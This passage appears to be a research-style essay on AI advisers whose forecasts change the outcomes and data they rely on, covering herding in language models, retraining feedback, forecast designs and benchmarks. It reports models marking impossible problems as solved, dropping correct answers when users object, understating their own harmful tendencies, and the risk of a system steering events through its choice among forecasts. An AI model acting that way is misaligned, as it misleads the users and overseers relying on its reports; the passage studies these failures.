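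For each model, the researchers ran one "world" of 1,440 users who knew nothing of the others' choices. They also ran eight worlds of 720 users who could see how many recommendations each song had so far, and another eight in which the titles also appeared in order of popularity. The counts started at zero in every world, and the worlds had no contact with one another. This is the same remedy as randomising towns, because influence stays inside each world and the researchers can compare whole worlds.

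The models herded strongly. The researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution of recommendations moved from the one in the independent world. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when users saw only the counts, and four times as large when the songs were also ordered by popularity. Different songs became hits in different worlds. In the popularity-ordered worlds, for all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 users predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did.

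Models designed to reason before answering herded much less than other models. When songs were listed in order of popularity, the other models moved 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models did, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. Herding also declined as models' scores on a general capability index rose, so the newest models may be less prone to it. The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to and downloaded songs, while the models read lyrics. Each world also contained copies of a single model, and a mixture of models might behave differently.

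Advisers can also give the same wrong answer without seeing one another's output. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, although different companies developed them. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 8% if their correlation is 0.77. Agreement among three assistants therefore adds much less evidence than it seems to. Competition between providers also does less to limit their combined influence if they all recommend the same thing.

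The evidence so far is against the idea that people who consult these models start to share their mistakes. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an online community's forecasts shifted slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but there was no separate effect once the analysis allowed for people moving towards the correct answer. Human errors had closely resembled the models' errors across subjects before the release, with a correlation of 0.87, and the resemblance then vanished. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out an effect on forecasters who used a model, because nobody recorded which ones did. It does show that similar errors are not enough to establish influence, since people made many of these mistakes before the release.

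### Errors that carry over between rounds of retraining

When developers retrain an adviser on data it has influenced, a chance error in one round affects the data for the next. In the petrol example the reaction function has a slope of 0.5, so a forecast that is 2 points too high by chance raises the true rate of shortages by 1 point, and the next forecast starts from there. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how this uncertainty accumulates. For a model with one parameter, their result for the variance in round t + 1 reduces to

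V(t + 1) = g²V(t) + σ²,

where σ² is the variance from sampling in the current round, and g is how far the next fit moves for each unit of change in the deployed model. If g and σ² stay the same, the variance settles at σ²/(1 − g²). For the petrol adviser, g is 0.5 and the variance ends up a third larger than σ². A developer who ignored the earlier rounds would report a 95% interval that contained the right value only about 91% of the time. If g were 0.9, the figure would be about 61%.

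Gao and colleagues tested the full method on a simulated lender whose higher interest rates drove away safer borrowers. With strong feedback, where g was about 0.57, nominal 95% intervals that ignored earlier rounds contained the value they were estimating 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the corrected intervals. Only 4.4% of the 95% intervals from a single fit contained the stable value that retraining would eventually reach, because those intervals described the data from the first deployment.

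With mild feedback, correcting for earlier rounds made almost no difference, although the interval from a single fit contained the stable value only 82% of the time. The correction also mattered little in a simulation of support for school pupils and in a test with a language-model router. A developer can't know in advance whether the correction will matter, because that depends on g. When the response to the model is unknown, Gao and colleagues estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the resulting data.

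## What should the adviser report?

A developer who has measured an adviser's influence still has to decide what the adviser should tell people. In the town where drivers worry about petrol, a delivery fails in 20% of weeks, and each percentage point in the announced chance of a shortage adds half a point to the real chance. Suppose also that drivers buy as usual if the adviser says nothing, and that the council can stop a rush from emptying the pumps by limiting how much each driver buys. The adviser could give any of five answers.

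| Answer | Question it answers | In the petrol town | What the adviser must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual forecast | What would happen if nobody read or acted on this? | 20% | What happens when nobody sees a forecast | People do read it |
| Self-consistent forecast | What will happen once people have heard this number? | 40% | How people respond to each number | There may be none, or several |
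| Conditional forecast | What will happen under each action? | 20% with a limit on purchases, 40% without | The effect of each action | Nobody sees the results of actions not taken |
| Set of values | Which probabilities could come about, however people read this answer? | 20% to 40% | How people respond to ranges as well as numbers | It may be too wide to use |
| No forecast | None | Silence, and a 20% chance | What people do when they hear nothing | People may need the information |

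The self-consistent forecast is correct, but publishing it doubles the chance of a shortage compared with saying nothing. The conditional forecast is more useful to the council because it shows that a limit on purchases would halve the chance.

### The counterfactual forecast as a baseline

Some researchers have proposed that a powerful AI system should answer only counterfactual questions. A system that predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer can't improve its score by choosing an answer that changes the world. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the prediction's premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer. If drivers hear "20%" and take it as the chance of a shortage this week, the chance rises to 30%. The 20% forecast was correct only if the adviser stayed silent.

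This is a good reason not to present a counterfactual forecast as a prediction of what will happen, but a much weaker reason not to report it as a baseline. A school deciding whether to tutor a group of pupils needs to know that 40% of them would drop out without help. That figure is still useful after the school has read it, because it can be compared with the 10% who would drop out with tutoring. A baseline also has only one correct value, and developers can check it against a holdout group.

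The adviser has to say which baseline it means. A patient's risk might be 30% if doctors treat the patient as usual without seeing the forecast, and 50% if nobody treats the patient. A hospital judging the software needs the 30% figure, while a doctor deciding whether to treat needs the 50% figure.

### One forecast for each action

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action the decision-maker might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the United Nations climate panel, which forecasts global temperatures for several levels of future pollution. For an outcome Y and an action A, the forecast is correct if

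F(Y | A = a) = P(Y | A = a, do(F)) for every action a.

The right-hand side still contains do(F), because announcing the forecast might change the outcome even when the action stays the same. Boeken and colleagues' theorem gives the condition under which this can't happen. Every causal path from the forecast to the outcome must run through the action, and nothing else may influence both the action and the outcome. Then

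P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Statisticians say that the action *screens off* the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference. The right-hand side no longer depends on what the adviser announces, so there is always exactly one correct forecast, and the adviser doesn't have to search for a number that stays correct once announced.

The epidemic example meets the condition because a forecast affects the outbreak only through officials' decision whether to impose social distancing. The forecasts of 0 with distancing and 1 without it are therefore correct whatever the officials' threshold is.

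The requirement about common causes is easy to overlook. Suppose officials also see hospital admissions that the adviser doesn't. If they impose distancing after a reassuring forecast, the admissions were probably alarming, so an outbreak is more likely than if they had acted on the forecast alone. The risk under distancing then varies with the forecast, even though the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision to impose distancing. The adviser can avoid this by forecasting P(Y | do(A)), the risk if officials impose distancing regardless of what they have seen, just as a lender needs the risk of default at an interest rate it sets regardless of the borrower. Estimating this risk requires a trial or records of everything the officials saw.

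### When public alarm changes the outcome

Now suppose newspapers publish the forecast. If the adviser says the risk of an outbreak without a distancing order is above 50%, so many people stay home voluntarily that the outbreak never comes. If it says the risk is 50% or less, people carry on as normal, and the outbreak comes unless officials order distancing. The adviser can still correctly forecast a risk of 0 for the case where officials order distancing. But the original problem returns for the case where they don't. No forecast is correct there, because any number above 50% makes the risk 0 and any other number makes it 100%.

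Boeken and colleagues proved that whenever a forecast can affect the outcome other than through the action, there can be a world in which no forecast is correct. Their proof constructs such a world from two different probability distributions, P₀ and P₁. If the forecast gives P₁ for at least one action, the outcome follows P₀, so the forecast is wrong for every action where it gives P₁. If the forecast never gives P₁, the outcome follows P₁, so the forecast is wrong for every action.

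That is a worst case, and a forecast that affects the outcome directly, not just through the action, often does less damage. In the petrol town without a limit on purchases, drivers react directly to the number they hear, but 40% is still correct. A correct forecast is no longer guaranteed when people react this way, but an adviser that knows how they respond can still look for a self-consistent number under each action.

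The adviser could also restore the guarantee by including the alarm in the conditions, forecasting the risk for each combination of an official order and a share of people who stay at home. Officials don't control how many people stay at home, so they would want a forecast of that too, and publishing it could change that number. Showing the forecast only to officials would prevent it from influencing the public, but it would also keep the information from people who could use it to protect themselves. Forecasting only a short time ahead is sometimes a better remedy. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of Covid-19 forecasters who did this so that new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers they were predicting.

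### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

After officials impose distancing, nobody learns whether an outbreak would have been certain without it. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is *observationally correct* if it is right for the actions people might take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the actions they would never take after hearing it.

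A forecast can pass every check and still be wrong about the best action. Suppose a job centre chooses between two training courses. Half of the people would find work after course A, and a quarter would after course B. The adviser correctly forecasts 25% for B but forecasts only 20% for A. The job centre therefore sends everyone to B, a quarter of them find work, and the adviser looks perfectly calibrated in the records. The numbers come from an example in Boeken and colleagues' paper, where making this mistake can even improve a forecaster's accuracy score.

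If the job centre sent 40 randomly chosen people to course A, about 20 would find work instead of the eight that the adviser forecast. That gap is far too large to put down to chance. A government can't easily run a similar trial in an epidemic, though it may be able to compare regions that acted differently. The adviser can at least report how many past cases support each forecast. A report of "20% for course A, based on no one who has taken it" would give the job centre a reason to try the course.

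### A founder with three correct forecasts

Conditional forecasts work best when the adviser knows which action its forecast will influence the outcome through. Heitzig considers a case where the influence is spread across many people's actions. A founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much funding the company gets. If the adviser announces 10% or 90%, the chance of success becomes the number announced. A forecast of 80% also makes itself true, but it is unstable. If the adviser starts slightly below 80% and keeps revising its forecast to account for the effect of the last one, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts slightly above, the forecast rises to 90%.

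An adviser that picks one of these numbers is deciding something about the founder's future that her question didn't settle. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the adviser announces the set C. The set should contain f(C), but this requirement alone doesn't determine which set to report. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet it, so the adviser would still have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% also meets it, whatever the facts.

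Heitzig's stronger requirement is

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here C′ is any narrower answer a reader might take from C, including no answer at all. However people narrow C down, the resulting chance must still be in C, and every value in C must be one that some reading would bring about. A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C can only add values to the right-hand side. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees that a smallest such set exists. Unlike the 1954 proofs, it allows jumps in people's responses.

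The adviser can build the set from nothing, starting with the result of staying silent. In Heitzig's numerical version, the founder then has a 40% chance of success, so 40% goes in. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, so 31% goes in as well, followed by the results of announcing 31%, or both numbers together, and so on. The smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus some separate values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because a process that starts at 40% never gets past the tipping point at 80%. Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant that must include every self-consistent number. For the founder, this variant gives 10% to 90%.

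Scattered values are awkward to report, so there is also an interval version. The interval is simple to find if two conditions hold. First, when the adviser announces a single number, the resulting chance must vary continuously with that number and never fall as it rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce a result outside those that the single numbers in it would produce. The interval then runs from the chance if the adviser says nothing to the number that repeated forecasts starting there would converge to. In the petrol town, the forecasts go 20%, 30%, 35% and on towards 40%, so the interval is 20% to 40%.

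The figures for the founder fall from 40% to 31%, 23%, 17% and so on towards 10%. Heitzig assumes that ambiguous answers unsettle her, which breaks the condition about ranges. Building the interval step by step still gives 10% to 40%, though. If investors read that as "about 25%", the chance of success becomes 18%, still within the range.

The width of such a range comes from the different ways people might respond to the answer, so more data on the start-up wouldn't narrow it. Readers could easily mistake it for ordinary uncertainty. The range can also be correct but nearly useless. In the epidemic example, an outbreak is certain if the adviser says nothing, but announcing that it is certain prevents it. The smallest set therefore contains 0% and 100%, and the interval version covers everything in between. Officials would learn far more from the two conditional forecasts. The adviser also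 has to estimate how people would respond to sets it has never announced, which Heitzig lists as an open problem.

### Who should choose?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would let the system release a single number but take the choice away from the model. In their design, a trained model called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and developers never train it on the effects of its own released answers. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a number q that satisfies

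q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate for the question y in the context x. This is the self-consistency condition again, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true response. If several numbers satisfy it, the code chooses by criteria that the developers have written down and auditors can inspect, such as a lower predicted chance of harm.

The two proposals give the founder very different chances of success. If the developers count her company's failure as a harm, an adviser following the Scaffold announces 90%, and she has a 90% chance. Under Heitzig's interval rule, the adviser announces 10% to 40%, and her chance is then about 22%, according to the example's formula. She is worse off because the interval rule doesn't choose between correct answers. But the Scaffold requires someone to define harm. A competitor might not count her failure as one, and auditing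 makes the developers' judgement visible without making it neutral.

The criteria also need an order of priority. When no number is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release the number with roughly the smallest gap between announcement and predicted result. In the epidemic example, that number is 50%, which lets the outbreak happen, although announcing 51% would prevent it. A Scaffold that considered harm only to break ties would wrongly choose 50%.

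Heitzig regards the two proposals as complementary, with the set rule as a possible criterion for the Scaffold. The rule reflects the view that the danger is an adviser's discretion rather than its influence. People consult an adviser because they want its answer to influence what they do. But a capable system that is free to pick among several correct answers could use that freedom to push events towards outcomes nobody asked for.

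The first half of this view is hard to dispute, since a navigation app that never changed anyone's route would be pointless. But advice can do harm even when the adviser has no discretion. The retrained radiotherapy model had only one forecast to give for patients with fast-growing tumours, and that forecast kept a useful treatment from them. Discretion could also return through the model's estimates of how investors would respond to each answer, because errors in those estimates would change the set just as choosing it directly would. Both proposals therefore depend on training that keeps the estimates accurate.

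Often the adviser can avoid the choice by identifying the factor through which its forecast affects the outcome. If the start-up's success depends on funding, the adviser could report a 90% chance of success with full funding and a 10% chance without. The founder and her investors would then understand the decision and make it themselves, rather than leaving it to the model or its developers. Reporting the set is more useful when the adviser can't tell which of many responses matters.

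### When to say nothing

Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if it releases the forecast, p₁, with the chance if it releases nothing, p₀, and withholds the forecast if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the developers choose. In the petrol town, releasing the self-consistent forecast raises the chance of a shortage from 20% to 40%, and the left-hand side is 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, the adviser would stay silent.

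The rule treats silence as the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. The epidemic is one of those cases, because officials won't act if they hear nothing. Silence can also reveal what the adviser expects. If it withholds its forecast only in weeks when a shortage is likely, drivers will soon learn to fill their tanks whenever no forecast appears. The adviser would do better to decide in advance which kinds of forecast it will never publish, and to tell people.

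### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page in April 2026, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in use. Developers must remove the risk that a system's outputs, which may be biased, will affect its later inputs, or make that risk as small as they can. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

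The rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect that July, postponed it. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include systems for credit assessment and law enforcement according to the National Law Review, is 2 December 2027. The European Commission's timeline gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

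As worded, the rule on feedback loops leaves out an adviser that stops learning after release, such as a navigation app with a fixed model, even though its advice can make its inputs out of date within minutes. Article 15(4) separately requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, including those that arise from interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also lists feedback loops among the causes of shifts in the data a model receives, alongside changes such as a new X-ray machine. But the rule on feedback loops is about how developers build a system, and doesn't require the system to tell a police commander or a doctor that following its advice will change the next set of records.

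### A warning for one decision

An *influence warning* states that acting on the advice will change particular inputs or outcomes, in which direction and, where possible, by how much. Research on forecasting with language models has not yet settled how to handle such effects. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for dealing with feedback between forecasts and outcomes as future work.

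Suppose a police commander asks how to divide 100 patrol visits a week between areas A and B. Each area has been getting 50, and officers have found a crime on 10% of their visits to both. Residents of A have recently reported more burglaries, so the adviser recommends moving visits there. Its answer could read:

> I recommend making 80 of the 100 weekly visits to area A and 20 to area B for the next eight weeks. Officers will then discover about 8 crimes a week in A and about 2 in B, instead of 5 in each, even if the amount of crime stays the same, so comparing the two areas by those totals would be misleading. Burglaries in A will probably fall, but there are no local data to show how far. I also recommend logging every visit, including those on which officers find nothing, and keeping residents' calls separate from officers' discoveries. I will need the log to update this advice after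 eight weeks, or as soon as the division of visits changes.

The figures for discoveries are 10% of the visits, so 80 visits give 8 and 20 give 2. Without the warning and the log, the commander might return a week later with only those totals, and A would appear to have four times as much crime as B. The warning gives the direction of the change in burglaries but not its size, because the evidence that patrols deter burglary comes from another police force. The warning also prepares the commander for a fall in burglaries, which might otherwise suggest that A never needed the extra patrols.

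Eight weeks is a compromise. After one week, officers would have made only 20 visits to B, too few to tell whether they were finding crime on 10% or 20% of them. After eight weeks they would have made 160, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points. A much longer wait would leave the commander relying on burglary reports from before the patrols moved.

People would soon stop reading a warning that came with every answer. The adviser can leave it out when the advice has no noticeable effect on the outcome or on any data the adviser will use again, such as when a commander asks what time the sun sets.

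## Do current language models notice their influence, and how could this be tested?

As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to ask a language model for advice and check whether it warns that acting on the advice will make the data it relied on out of date. The military decision simulations described earlier didn't check for this either. The best available evidence comes from tests of the separate skills needed to give such a warning.

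### Records that are better left unread

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models notice when looking something up would hurt their chances of success. The test consists of 60 short stories about time travel. In one, a dance troupe can perform only if its dragon head went onto a van on Saturday and the troupe goes to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded the head. On Sunday the model can read some records before it travels back, once, and can load the head itself. But whatever it has seen in the records stays true. The model needs to read a city notice to learn which gate is right. It can also look at a photo, taken after the van left, that shows whether the head stayed behind. If the photo shows the head, the model can no longer load it. Reading only the notice guarantees success, while looking at the photo before travelling back cuts the chance to 30%.

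Thirty of the stories contain a trap record, like the photo, that the best plan leaves unread. Five models played each of these stories 12 times under each set of rules. The table gives the percentage of games in which they read the trap record.

| Model | Reading has no consequences | Reading can block a change | One reminder in the rules | A reminder on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
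| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 27 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 71 | 70 |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences, and they understood that reading a record could block a change. After reading a trap record, Haiku and Luna hardly ever attempted the change they had made impossible. Sonnet often attempted it, but nearly always wrote that it would fail. In one game, Haiku calculated that travelling back at once gave it a 60% chance of success, and that an unlucky reading would make the task impossible. It read the record anyway, which halved its chances.

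The reminder was a single sentence saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible. It was attached to every record, including harmless ones, and worked as well as notes that named exactly what each record would block. So these three models could work out the consequences of reading, but did so reliably only when prompted at the right moment. Zhang suggests that developers of AI agents might do better to attach such reminders to each tool than to state them once in the general instructions, though the study didn't test this.

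The exact rates mean little outside the test, since Sonnet's rose to 77% and Luna's fell to 25% when Zhang reworded the rule without changing its meaning. The four newer models were current when Zhang ran the test in late November 2026, although none is its developer's strongest. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024.

Advising is harder than this game in some ways. Zhang told the models that what they read would stay true, whereas people seldom tell an adviser that its advice will change the next set of records. In the game, the model also lost one of its own options within a few turns, but the effects of advice pass through other people and may take months to appear. On the other hand, time travel is an odd setting, and models have been trained on far more text about traffic jams and bank runs. An adviser also rarely needs to hold back completely, because it can add a warning to its advice.

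### Records with missing cases

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on a problem with selective labels. The model designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven components. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submits a final design, which the researchers test on 1,000 drones. In many of the 14 scenarios, the model sees damage only on the drones that survive. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most survivors have broken antennas. A model that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the drones easier to find.

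The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs and 49% for the starting design submitted unchanged. Replacing the survivors-only data with a balanced sample raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5% for models that worked over many turns, and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that received all the data at once.

Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that the first group gained more because biased early results had led those models to choose batches that produced more biased results. This would be a feedback loop that the models created themselves. The evidence is weak, though, because the two gains differ by only 1.5 percentage points and the two set-ups differed in other ways. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have since released newer generations.

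Some of those newer models did better on a similar problem. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave models 15 experiments to find out why a system such as a greenhouse was producing less and recommend a fix using about 25 controls. In one of the nine types of problem, a selection process had filtered the records. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix for 56% of these problems, GPT-6.1 Sol for 50% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 58%. All three did at least as well on these as on the other types. OpenAI has since released newer versions of both its models.

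However, a model can find a fix by trial and error without noticing that the records are incomplete. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tried them fixed nearly as many systems overall as GPT-6 Astra. Many advisers couldn't rely on trial and error, because a hospital or an army won't let them run 15 experiments.

The second part of ACED specified which causal effect or probability to estimate. With the best set-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 of these questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% correctly. Yet Gemini hardly ever repaired a system in the first part, so a model that can answer a causal question may still fail to identify that question on its own. ACED doesn't cover changes over time, so it can't show whether a model would predict a feedback loop. The researchers also mention InterveneBench, another 2026 benchmark,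 which tests reasoning about interventions and study design in real social systems.

An adviser also has to weigh competing explanations for what it sees. If recorded crime rises, someone who learns that patrols have doubled should become less confident that crime itself has risen, an inference that psychologists call *explaining away*. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models a set of questions with this structure that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. They measured explaining away as

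P(first cause | effect, second cause absent) − P(first cause | effect, second cause present).

The students' answers gave about 0.1, and most models' answers gave much more. Most models also allowed less than the students did for causes that the text didn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, treated the stated causes as almost the whole explanation. The questions had no correct numerical answers, because they didn't say how common each cause was. But if the pattern holds for advisers, one that knows about extra patrols should discount the rise in recorded crime, while one that hasn't been told about them will be too ready to attribute the rise to more crime. Usually, nobody has mentioned the adviser's own influence.

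Models can be misled even when the influence is visible. In the song experiments by Hashemi and colleagues, models were more likely to pick a song for assessment if it had an early lead, and they then judged it more favourably. Even the reasoning models, which herded less, didn't reliably correct a misleading early lead.

### Predicting their own behaviour

To foresee a feedback loop, an adviser has to predict what it will recommend when it sees the data its advice has changed. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict their own behaviour. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each of many subjects when a user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. The tests covered nine sets of behaviours and 12 models or versions of models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two that now have successors, Claude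 Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. An average of how other models had behaved was a much better predictor, at 0.53, and used no input from the model itself. When a behaviour was harmful, models predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

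Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their descriptions of themselves were partly out of date. This is the same problem the petrol adviser has, because a self-description is correct only if it remains true after the model has learned it.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could answer narrower questions about themselves, such as whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one case, misleading text added to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted no change. Training improved such predictions in three families of open models, though a model was not consistently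 better than other models at predicting its own behavior.

Zeng and colleagues also recomputed the correct answers as training changed the model, but this made no significant difference to its performance. They had expected this because their training altered the models only slightly. The shift that Blandfort and Pawar found may therefore matter less for small updates. Either way, a developer who wants to know how an adviser will behave should look at records of what it has done, because in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a different model that read such records predicted the behaviour better than the model itself did.

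### Pairs that differ in one sentence

A direct test needs cases with a feedback loop and nearly identical cases without one, because otherwise a model that warned about everything would get full marks. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used a similar design, with 30 pairs of mechanics problems in which changing one value or assumption made the second problem impossible. Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as solved. A test of influence should therefore score whether a model notices its influence separately from what it recommends.

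Suppose a council makes 200 restaurant inspections a month, divided between two districts, North and South, which have the same number of restaurants. Last month its inspectors made 100 visits to each district and found 30 violations in North and 10 in South. The council wants each district's share of visits to match its share of violations. It asks the adviser how to divide the visits next month and in the months after that. One version of the case ends with "We will update the division each month using our own inspectors' counts." The other ends with "We will update it using the counts of an outside agency, which inspects 100 restaurants in each district every month."

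In both versions, the right division for next month is 150 visits to North and 50 to South. Later months depend on each version's last sentence. In the simulator, the number of violations that inspectors find equals the district's violation rate times the number of visits. With 150 visits at 30% and 50 at 10%, the council's inspectors will find 45 violations in North and 5 in South. If the council divides the visits by those totals, North will get 180 visits the month after and 193 the month after that, even though hygiene hasn't changed. The agency's counts would stay at 30 and 10.

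| Score | Correct answer with the loop | Correct answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the loop | The new division will change the counts used for later divisions | No warning |
| Naming the affected input | The council's own violation counts | None |
| Estimating the change | 45 in North and 5 in South, instead of 30 and 10 | Still 30 and 10 |
| Altering the recommendation | Divide the counts by the number of visits before using them | Use the agency's counts as they are |

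The tester should choose the division of visits for which the model estimates the counts. If the model could choose, it might steer instead of learning, in the terms used earlier, by recommending that each district keep its 100 visits. "No change" would then be the right answer, and the model would get full marks for an easy forecast.

The estimate also needs a sensible baseline. Zeng and colleagues gave credit only for beating a crude rule that ignores the details of each case. Here that rule is to expect no change, which is wrong by 15 violations in North and 5 in South, or 20 in total. A model that predicts 40 and 8 is wrong by 8 in total, which is 60% less.

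To score the recommendation, the tester can run the model's rule in the simulator for a year and measure how far the visits drift from 150 and 50. A model that gives a perfect warning but then recommends using the raw counts would score well on the first three measures and badly on this one. Another model might divide by visits out of habit, without realising why it matters.

In harder versions of the test, inspections could improve hygiene. If every 25 extra visits lower a district's violation rate by one percentage point, and every 25 fewer raise it by one, the inspectors will find 42 violations in North and 6 in South. The case would have to include enough past data to work out how visits affect the violation rate. Without that data, the best answer would give the direction of the change and say that its size is unknown.

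The council example covers only one way that advice can spoil data. In another pair of cases, a school could either act on its dropout forecasts or file them until the pupils have left. In another, a lender could either publish its scoring formula or keep it secret. A further pair could cover advice that enters the record as an observation, with a doctor's AI assistant storing its suggested diagnosis either in the notes it will read at the next visit or in a separate file it never opens.

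Simulated councils are tidier than real ones, so a fuller test would include some real events. It could adapt the design of *No Note Is an Island* (2026), in which models forecast how policy changes affected activity on Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system. A statistical model fitted to data from before each change estimates what would have happened without it. Activity that differs from this estimate by more than 20% counts as an increase or a decrease. The right answer is "increase" for 16 of the 40 questions, so a model that always gave that answer would score 40%. The questions come from only five policy changes, and the estimates could be wrong. A simulator avoids both problems because the tester can create as many cases as needed and knows what would have happened otherwise in each.

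### How false alarms swamp correct warnings

Suppose a model detects 80% of feedback loops and raises a false alarm in 40% of cases without one. In a test made of pairs, half of the cases have a loop, so two thirds of the model's warnings are correct. But most requests for advice probably don't involve a loop. If 5% do, then 50 out of 1,000 requests have a loop and 950 don't. The model gives 40 correct warnings and 380 false ones, so only about 10% of its warnings are correct.

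In general, if a share p of cases has a loop, the model detects a share d of them, and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of warnings that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

In this example, detecting more loops would barely increase the share of warnings that are correct. Even if the model detected every loop, only 12% of its warnings would be correct. For half of them to be correct while detection stayed at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to about 4%.

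Some current models raise this many false alarms on other tasks. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on designs for beams and spinning disks. Half the designs were physically impossible. GPT-6 Luna flagged 29 of the 38 impossible designs (76%) and 18 of the 38 valid ones (47%). If it flagged feedback loops at the same rates and 5% of cases had one, about 8% of its warnings would be correct. Most of the other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, raised no false alarms.

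A model that raises no false alarms on 38 valid cases could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, even a model that detected every loop would be wrong in 60% of its warnings when loops are rare. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 cases without a loop and no false alarms among them. A good test would therefore combine the pairs with several hundred ordinary requests.

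At 380 false warnings for every 40 correct ones, the warnings are worthwhile only if catching a loop does more than 9.5 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. That may be true for a police force about to redirect its patrols for a year, but it is unlikely for someone choosing a restaurant. This calculation also leaves out people who stop reading warnings altogether. The share of cases with a loop varies with the adviser's job. An adviser that only allocates patrols would face a loop in most of its cases, so it could warn far more readily than a general assistant.

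### Asking directly

A model may fail to mention a loop because it can't recognise one or because nothing in the request prompted it to look. The second study by Yang and Wang illustrates the difference. When they asked Claude Opus 5 for a full set of calculations, it rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, although it calculated the beams' limits correctly when asked for those alone. When they asked only whether each load or speed in a new set of designs was achievable, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 valid ones.

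A test of influence should therefore present each case in at least three versions: an ordinary request for advice, one that adds a general reminder that advice can change the data, and one that asks directly whether following the recommendation would change any of the model's inputs. Suppose a model detects 20% of loops in the first version and 90% in the third. Without retraining the model, the developer could have the software ask it the direct question after every recommendation. If the model detected only 30% even when asked, the question would not be enough. Zhang's results suggest also trying the reminder in different places, such as once at the start and next to each table of data.

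The tester should measure false alarms and the quality of the advice under every version, because prompting can increase false alarms and worsen the advice. In their study of problem pairs, Yang and Wang retested four models with a reply form changed to ask for the type of flaw and a reason. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

Users mostly make ordinary requests, so the score without prompting describes what they will get unless the developer adds a check.

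### Models that recognise a test

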